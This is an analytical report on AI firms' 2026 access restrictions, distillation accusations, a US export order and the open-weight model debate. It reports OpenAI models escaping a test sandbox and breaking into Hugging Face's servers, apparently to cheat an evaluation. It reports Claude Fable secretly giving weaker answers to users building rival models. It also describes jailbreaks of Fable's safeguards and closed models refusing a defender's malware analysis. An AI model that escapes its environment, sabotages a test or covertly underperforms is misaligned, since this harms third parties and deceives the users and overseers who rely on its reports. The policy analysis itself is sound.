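Nobody outside the companies can tell yet whether risky conduct has fallen. The most useful evidence would be how often the new protections catch attempts to train on OpenAI's outputs or to misuse Astra, and whether SpaceX stops those attempts.

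## Access limits justified by security

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly cited contracts and competition when they cut off coding companies, but they have also limited access on security grounds. Both refuse customers in China and have accused Chinese developers of copying their models, and Anthropic at first gave its best hacking model only to organizations it chose. In June 2026 the US government used the same kind of argument to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

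### Location and ownership

OpenAI never officially offered its services in China, but many developers there used its API until July 2024, when OpenAI began blocking traffic from countries it didn't support. Its notice cited its list of supported countries and didn't name a particular danger. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese competitors offered deals to the customers OpenAI had turned away. Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to some businesses in China through its cloud, so the block sent business to rivals without keeping OpenAI's models out of the country.

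Anthropic tightened its access rules in September 2025. It already refused commercial service to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Its new terms also excluded "companies or organizations whose ownership structures subject them to control" from such places, wherever they operate. Daily Tribune (2025) reported that the rule would affect any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions. The Decoder called it the first such rule by a major US AI company.

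OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* noted that the rule could apply to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* quoted Anthropic's concern that Chinese-controlled companies could build products that "ultimately serve adversarial military and intelligence services." But according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), Anthropic also wanted to keep a US adversary from advancing in AI. Because Anthropic sells AI, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all develop their own models, that second aim is hard to separate from holding back competitors.

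Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive had discussed the lost revenue with the Financial Times, and TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the loss in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $300 million would have been 6 percent of it. That is a real sacrifice if the figure is right, but the figure comes from the company, and Anthropic could have resold some of the capacity to other customers.

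The ownership test is a crude measure of danger. A game studio in Los Angeles would lose access to Claude if Tencent owned 60 percent of it, while a careless American laboratory could stay a customer. The best defense of the rule is that Chinese law can require companies to help the state's intelligence services, and Anthropic can check who owns a customer much more easily than it can find out where the customer's work ends up. But Anthropic published no evidence that the companies it excluded had put Claude to military use.

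### The distillation accusations

Anthropic made the most detailed public accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), saying that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
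| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata. It said it had matched some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted that company's public product plans, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own services. This is good evidence if Anthropic described it accurately, but Anthropic didn't release the underlying records.

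Other companies made similar complaints the same month. Newsday reported that OpenAI told US lawmakers China was "appropriating and repackaging American innovation." According to Lawfare, Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

The White House took up the issue on April 23, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly Chinese actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, he wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable while developing its new Kimi K3 model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

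Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, withdrew it on June 12 and restored it on July 1. It was therefore on general sale for only about two and a half weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. That was too short a time for Fable's answers to have shaped the long first stage of K3's training, but Moonshot could have used them in the final stages. Anthropic said another developer, MiniMax, had redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

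China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation against Moonshot, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. The second point is true, and Musk's testimony about xAI supports it, but it doesn't show that the denial is true. In September 2025, DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation about OpenAI's models by saying that the web pages in its training data included some text written by those models, but that it hadn't added such text on purpose.

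### How much distillation can transfer

Researchers have found that the benefit depends on what the copied answers cover. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley reported in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but closed little of the gap in ability, except on tasks the answers covered well. DeepSeek got better results with a narrower aim. In January 2025 it made several small open models much better at mathematics and programming by training them on about 800,000 examples, prepared mostly with its own R1 model.

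By that measure, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have taught a model a great deal about coding. DeepSeek's 150,000 could have helped with a particular skill but are unlikely to explain its models' overall quality. Kratsios acknowledged in his April memo that copying doesn't reproduce the full abilities of the original, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favors sanctions against the accused companies but concedes that the public debate has relied on disclosures by the targeted developers, and that the record doesn't yet show how important distillation was to any one laboratory's work.

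Copying can cost far less than original research. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens, they would have cost about $800,000 in total. On that estimate, Anthropic gave up very little revenue by closing the accounts, while it was protecting abilities that customers pay for.

Anthropic argued that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, but Anthropic published no tests of the safeguards in the accused companies' models. It also argued that its findings strengthened the case for US export controls on chips, which raise the same rivals' costs.

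Anthropic treated xAI less harshly than it treated Chinese companies, and kept doing business with xAI's parent company despite the reported distillation and xAI's weaker safeguards. A fear of military use could explain the difference, but a fear of copied models without safeguards could not, since that fear would apply to xAI too.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It didn't plan to sell the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the first 11 outside organizations to get it for defensive work. They were nine technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More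 than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic's list included Google, which sells some of the models that compete most directly with Claude, and Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop their own models. This is strong evidence that Anthropic didn't restrict Mythos to keep it from rivals, though all three companies also resell Claude through their clouds, and Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. The list didn't include OpenAI, Meta or xAI. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare, but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

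The restriction may have mattered more to competition in another market, security services. A smaller security company without Mythos would have had to compete against CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks with a weaker tool. Anthropic had a reason to start with companies whose software protects many others, but that choice favors companies that are already large.

### Testing the claimed danger

The most thorough outside check is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI on June 11, 2026. Epoch distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), two skills that Anthropic had claimed together.

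To measure skill at exploits, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. In one attack simulated by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the whole sequence in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. The institute's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, calls the model a step up in a field that was already moving fast.

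The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 notable organizations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners a lot of free computing to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same amount of computing. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily audited program, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

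Skeptics therefore had some grounds to doubt half of Anthropic's claim. A month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security experts had reacted in a measured way and that some thought the wider response overblown. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos. Epoch said such results arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos and several benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models.

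### Marketing, gatekeeping and the wider release

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in a newsletter on the technology business, makes the best case for reading Anthropic's access limits as commercial. It accepts that Mythos may have justified a cautious release, but objects that Anthropic's safety policies keep matching its business interests, which the essay sarcastically calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world." It also accepts that Anthropic's leaders believe the reasons they give, and considers this more worrying than cynicism.

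The timing gives this reading some support. On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally. On June 9 it released one to the public, Claude Fable 5. Fable was the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but separate AI systems watched for dangerous requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also confidentially filed for a stock market listing shortly before the release, and in May it had rented the data center that eased its shortage of computing power.

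Nothing in the public record shows that these events set the date. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release such models once the safeguards were ready, and it had tested the safeguards seriously. It said that participants in an outside bounty program had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. It also disclosed that the UK institute had made progress toward one. Still, Anthropic was short of computing power in April, so it lost less by holding back a model that month than it would have in June.

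Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60 percent less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic began keeping all business customers' Fable data for 30 days, which it said it needed to detect attacks. It said it wouldn't train on the data, but Stratechery predicted that it would eventually start doing so because the data was so valuable.

### The hidden limit on AI research

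One of Fable's safeguards was aimed at competitors. If a user asked for help building a frontier language model, Fable would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It wrote in its technical documentation that it was worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. It added that its terms already banned building competing models, and that the new limit would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms."

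Criticism came within hours, some of it from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs." Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic apologized the next day and promised to make the limit visible. Anthropic kept the limit but now openly sends affected requests to Opus 4.8.

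This is the clearest case of Anthropic using a safety mechanism to enforce a commercial term. The limit applied to careful and careless developers alike, and Anthropic had no measurement of the danger comparable to the cyber tests. Howard's objection is hard to answer on safety grounds alone, because if speeding up frontier research is dangerous, Anthropic's own research is part of the danger. Anthropic would presumably reply that its precautions are better, but it hadn't offered to exempt competitors who could show that theirs were as good.

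### The government order of June 2026

On June 12, three days after releasing Fable, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

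The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions an unconfirmed suggestion from anonymous sources that officials feared a group linked to China might use the method. The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms, but nobody has shown that their earlier dispute led to the order. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) noted that the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March.

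In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the concern, and that withdrawing models over such narrow findings would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but it named the models, and the government didn't publish any contrary tests.

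The order ended in two steps. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners," Fortune (2026) reported. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new safeguard. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the safeguard blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

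Critics asked why a company that wanted the government to have power over unsafe releases would fight the government for using it. Anthropic answered that it had asked for a process set out in law, with clear standards and technical evidence. This is consistent with its earlier position, and the order met none of those conditions. For 18 days, Anthropic's best models effectively needed a license, but there was no published test for getting one.

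Anthropic lost sales, though nobody has published a figure. The immediate loss may have been modest, because customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 and Fable had been free to subscribers until June 22. OpenAI was also limited in its ability to win those customers. It released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers in late June at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). But Chinese developers could keep releasing open-weight models.

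### The five questions

| Limit | Evidence of the danger | Effect on Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership rule | None published about the customers it excluded | Reported loss in the hundreds of millions |
| Closing distillation accounts | Detailed account of copying, little on resulting harm | Protected it |
| Restricting Mythos Preview | Strong for exploits, unclear for finding flaws | Delayed general sales |
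| Limiting AI research with Fable | None published; Anthropic was uncertain | Protected it |
| Government order | Other models could reportedly do the same | Lost sales for 18 days |

Each restriction burdened different people. The ownership rule burdened Chinese-owned companies whether or not they did anything dangerous, and the government order burdened foreign nationals in much the same way. While Mythos was restricted, security teams outside the program had to defend their systems with weaker tools, although attackers had to do without it too.

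The ownership rule is also the best evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a stated security concern. The $100 million in credits for Mythos is weaker evidence, because that figure reflects the price Anthropic charges rather than what the usage costs to supply, and because the partners' success advertised the model.

Anthropic could have reviewed Chinese-owned subsidiaries one at a time and approved harmless uses, much as it did for security professionals in October 2026, when it opened three levels of access to its models' cyber abilities for those who qualified. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had suggested releasing a version of Mythos that refused too many cyber requests or passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic did almost exactly this two months later. If its June 2 statement about safeguards was accurate, it couldn't have done so safely in April. The government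 could have given Anthropic a few days to fix the reported weakness before ordering a shutdown.

It is hardest to judge whether risky conduct fell among the Chinese developers. If the White House was right about Kimi K3, neither the ownership rule nor the account closures had stopped Moonshot. Mythos's partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. That is a benefit where someone fixed them, but Anthropic acknowledged that checking and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. The head start was also temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models was already undermining attempts to keep such abilities in trusted hands.

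## The fight over open-weight models in 2026

A leading AI developer can cut off its own customers, but not a company that has downloaded another developer's model. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model almost as good as the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials in Washington discussed restricting such models, and much of the US technology industry signed a letter asking them not to. Anthropic didn't sign, and critics accused it of using safety arguments to get rid of cheaper competitors.

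### Kimi K3's price and performance

Moonshot began selling access to K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. In blind tests, developers preferred K3's front-end code (the part of a program that users see) to that of every leading US model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 came slightly behind the leaders on a broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

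| Model | Index score | Price per million output tokens | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $50 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $30 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $15 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | – | $1.80 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but a customer who switched from Sol saved only about 10 percent per task. Older Chinese open-weight models were far cheaper, at $0.32 per task for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 also had a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor. Handy AI's *Model Drop* criticized Moonshot for releasing K3 without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe their safety tests.

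K3's weights were a bigger threat to the incumbents than Moonshot's own service. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days because demand far exceeded its computing capacity. Once other companies could run K3 on their own servers, Moonshot's capacity no longer limited the model's use.

### What Washington considered

Some officials had wanted to act earlier. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that face US export restrictions. Security agencies considered an official warning, and the White House considered making US companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Commerce also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at the models. Officials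 who feared these plans would slow innovation blocked all of them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration held back again in June 2026 to avoid friction with Beijing.

K3 revived the idea. After the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table." A White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this claim (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

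These measures couldn't easily have stopped Americans from using K3. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, explained that an Entity List designation restricts what American companies may supply to the listed company, but doesn't forbid anyone to download its public files. For example, models from Zhipu, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, remained available to American companies even though Zhipu was on the list. The emergency law behind many US sanctions also exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked parts of the government's restrictions on TikTok. Stout thought restrictions on services and purchases would have a stronger legal basis.

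One anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, the leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. The source didn't name the labs, and "their allies" could mean almost anyone, so the Axios report doesn't establish what any one company asked for.

Axios also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Amodei had argued that a developer can't update a model's safeguards or withdraw access after releasing the weights. OpenAI warned about distillation and wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, but its spokesperson said Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness." Both companies would benefit if officials acted on their concerns, but this isn't evidence that they jointly requested a ban.

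Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thought the labs' chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. But executives who thought the models were dangerous would also have a reason to lobby against them.

### Ball, Sacks and the use of official warnings

Dean Ball, who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, set off a separate argument with a series of posts on X. He rated K3 about equal to the best public models of early 2026 and didn't think distillation could explain its quality. But he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist," arguing that free models discourage companies from investing in better ones. He feared the result would be "full AI communism," in which the state supplied AI as public infrastructure.

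According to Basira (2026), Ball thought a ban was foolish and expected the Trump administration to create regulatory risk around Chinese models. Agencies would issue soft guidance suggesting that the models might contain backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control. "It needn't be that well justified," he wrote.

Such a warning could deter companies from using a model without forbidding it. Suppose a bank saves $300,000 a year by using a Chinese model, and switching on a regulator's order would cost it $2 million. If the bank sees a 5 percent chance of such an order each year, the expected cost is $100,000 a year, so it keeps the model. If a vague warning raises the chance to 20 percent, the expected cost rises to $400,000 and the bank switches, whether or not the backdoor exists.

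David Sacks, who co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, replied that he couldn't tell whether Ball was confessing to a regulatory capture strategy or predicting one. Either way, he objected to using regulatory uncertainty as a competitive weapon. A day or so before Axios's July 20 report, he had written that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition."

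Readers still disagree about what Ball meant. CEPA's *AI Confusion* describes him as advocating the guidance, while Stout treats it as a prediction. Ball posted a clarification, according to The AI Daily Brief. His reported words read more like a prediction, though not a disapproving one. They also matched what a source familiar with the government's discussions told Axios about a push to highlight possible backdoors in Chinese models. None of this shows that OpenAI had asked for such guidance.

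Ball's economic argument can be made more strongly than the phrase "AI communism" suggests. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month until a free one matches it. Its developer takes in $2.4 billion if that happens after 12 months, but only breaks even if it happens after five. Stout answered that free software such as Linux hasn't ended investment, because companies found other things to sell. He added that if customers switch to a free model, they have decided the better one isn't worth its price. That is a good reason not to protect the incumbents' revenue, but it doesn't show that companies would keep spending as much on new models.

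### The open letter of July 24

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signers when it appeared on July 24, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. By August 2 it had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with leading the campaign, while Willison credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter.

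The letter's signers supported open-weight models on economic and security grounds. They said startups, universities and ordinary businesses could build on these models without training their own or paying frontier prices for routine work. They also said competition would lower prices, and customers could keep control of their data without depending on one supplier. They defended distillation as a common technique and said targeted laws and contracts should deal with unlawful copying.

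On security, the signers admitted that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure." They wanted the government to fund shared computing and avoid "premature restrictions."

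The letter didn't mention China, although the best open-weight models were Chinese and the possible restrictions concerned them. It also didn't explain what should happen if a test showed that an open-weight model was dangerous.

OpenAI and Google didn't sign the first version of the letter but added their names over the following weekend. Amazon and SpaceX also appear on the longer list of signers in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Signing required little of these companies, since the letter didn't commit anyone to release weights, and OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed. The list doesn't prove that those two had changed their minds, or that Anthropic, which didn't sign, wanted a ban.

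### What the signers stood to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models, so cheaper models can increase its sales if customers use them more. Suppose a customer pays a closed developer $100, of which $40 goes on computing. If a cloud company can do the same work with an open-weight model for $50, $40 still goes on computing. But if the lower price leads the customer to do twice as much work, the customer spends $100 again, and $80 of it goes on computing.

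Nvidia therefore gains only if demand grows a lot as prices fall. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* cites an estimate that token use has grown about 17,000-fold in four years while prices have fallen. Better models must also have caused much of that growth, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of lower prices.

Cloud companies benefit in the same way. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can rent out servers for open-weight models and also sell access to closed ones. Because Meta has advertising income, it has much less to lose from free models than Anthropic does.

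Open-weight models lower startups' bills and give them another supplier. Y Combinator and 178 other companies and founders had written their own letter on July 22. According to the Atlantic Council, the letter cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network in which nearly half the respondents used open-weight models in their products. Foundation Capital was unusually direct about its interest as an investor, writing that open models were "crucial" for the startups it backs.

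Some later signers had also depended on Anthropic, including OpenCode and OpenClaw, whose users had lost flat-rate access to Claude earlier that year, and Cognition, which owned Windsurf. The signers' interests don't make their arguments wrong, and the same is true of Anthropic.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei published his answer on Anthropic's website on July 27. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said banning US companies from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

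His greater worry was that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military superiority or repression, which it could do whether or not the weights were public. He also worried that criminals or terrorists would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would behave dangerously. He thought open weights could increase this second risk.

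Amodei wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and deter industrial-scale distillation. He also called for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, with weaker models from startups and universities exempt.

He agreed with much of the open letter but not its claims about security. His counterexample was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone weaponize a virus, while developing and distributing a defense would take years.

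Nothing in the public record contradicts Amodei's denial that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models as a category. But a company could want rules that kept the best open-weight models off the market without wanting to ban them all.

### Whether the measures would amount to a ban

Mike Masnick made this accusation in Techdirt (2026), writing that Amodei opposed a ban but wanted to "ban all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible." He asked why it matters whether a model's developer used distillation if mandatory tests catch dangerous models. He concluded that action against distillation would only hurt cheaper competitors, and that mandatory testing could become so expensive that only large companies could afford it.

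Masnick's point about distillation holds for Amodei's second worry but not his first. A US safety test would not affect a model that China's army used in secret, but limits on chips and copying might make that model weaker. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) accepts that such limits may be sound US policy but says the argument for them isn't about safety, because the objection is to which state has the capability. The limits would also protect Anthropic against competition from Moonshot.

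Neither measure would ban open weights, and an American developer that trained its own model could still publish it. Mandatory testing could come closer to a ban, depending on what a model had to do to pass. Amodei's post didn't say what should happen to a model that failed. But in June Anthropic had proposed letting the government block a frontier model that failed independent tests, with penalties tied to worldwide revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

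A test designed for weights that nobody can recall would probably have to do four things:

1. Measure what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards, because anyone who downloads it can try. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost for a recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.
2. Compare the result with what attackers can already get. If an equally capable model is free to download, blocking another one prevents little harm.
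3. Measure how much work it takes to restore a dangerous ability that the developer has removed. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules. If a developer could keep a dangerous ability in one module and leave it out of the released weights, the model might pass.
4. Finish before the weights come out. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before publishing them, and a regulator could use such a period for testing.

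The same test would have different consequences for open and closed models.

| Model | If the test counts only raw ability | If the test also counts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, open or closed | Passes | Passes |
| Dangerous ability, closed | Fails | Can pass if monitoring and refusals work |
| Dangerous ability, open | Fails | Fails unless its safeguards survive modification |

Anthropic would presumably want a test that takes safeguards into account, because one based on raw ability would also have stopped it from selling Fable. If safeguards counted, an open-weight developer near the frontier might have to keep its weights private, though it could still sell the model through an API. That would ban only the release of the most capable open-weight models. The ban would be justified if the danger was real and releasing the weights added to it, which was also the central question in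 the argument over SB 1047.

That ban might soon cover the models people most want. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander called Anthropic's position ambiguous, because the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Less than a year later, in September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had refused to sell to the public in April. Under a test based on Anthropic's April decision, Zhipu would have had to keep its weights private.

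Exempting weaker models addresses Masnick's concern about cost only temporarily. If the threshold is a fixed level of ability, open-weight developers will reach it a few months after the incumbents, and startups will follow as training gets cheaper. If the threshold rises with the frontier, a model that was too dangerous to release last year becomes exempt this year. An exempt model can also become more dangerous if somebody trains it further after release. A test for catastrophic risks would also miss crimes such as fraud and harassment, for which a weaker model may be good enough.

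China is the more serious difficulty. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and he hoped Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons. If it didn't, the United States could still require the tests for access to its market, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes. But if a Chinese model failed, law-abiding American businesses would lose access to it while criminals could still use it. Amodei found the same flaw in a ban. American open-weight developers would also have to obey the rule, so it might leave Chinese models with less competition.

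### The Hugging Face attack

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking skill in a closed test environment, with their usual refusals reduced. The models found a flaw in the system that supplied software to the environment, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI didn't identify the problem for about ten days, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

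Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, but they refused because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, on its own hardware to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that this took hours instead of days and that no sensitive data left the company.

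The incident was strong evidence for part of the open letter. OpenAI's models caused harm even though their weights were private, while the victim relied on an open-weight model from a company on the US government's Entity List. The incident also gave officials a reason to apply any safety test to how developers use their models internally before release.

The incident was weaker evidence that open-weight models are safe. The attackers included a model more capable than any OpenAI had released, running with reduced safeguards, and anyone can run an open-weight model that way. Uren expected open-weight models to be capable of similar attacks before long. The closed developers could also have solved Hugging Face's problem by verifying professional defenders and giving them fewer restrictions, but that wouldn't have satisfied a company that didn't want to send its data to an outside developer.

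### Other evidence on risk

The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. It tested Chinese models from mid-April, and K3 was better than those. The gap can reassure supporters of open weights, since it gives defenders with closed models several months to prepare. On the other side, thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a better model before attackers get an equal one, because patching takes time. An open release can at best give both sides equal tools.

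Masnick answered by pointing to open-source software, where public code has often led to quicker repairs. The comparison works for flaws in the model itself, but less well when an attacker uses the model to find flaws in other people's software, since the attacker can keep an old copy and has no reason to install an update.

Some evidence now comes from real attacks. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committee, citing public reports, said the hackers had used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open-weight models in serious attacks. It doesn't show that the attacks would have failed without one, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are also good at hacking and their safeguards sometimes fail.

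There is much less evidence about biological attacks, which could do far more damage. Alexander preferred to wait because he expected AI to make small attacks somewhat worse before it made huge ones possible, and governments to respond quickly to the first casualties. He admitted that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack might come first as a warning. Amodei's case for testing before release is strongest for biological risks, because nobody could recall the weights after a mistake.

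### The House report and later measures

In August the federal government was running a voluntary safety review of new models. MacCarthy (2026) noted in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excluded open-weight models. If so, this was the opposite of what the capture theory predicts, since the review took up closed developers' time and spared their open-weight competitors.

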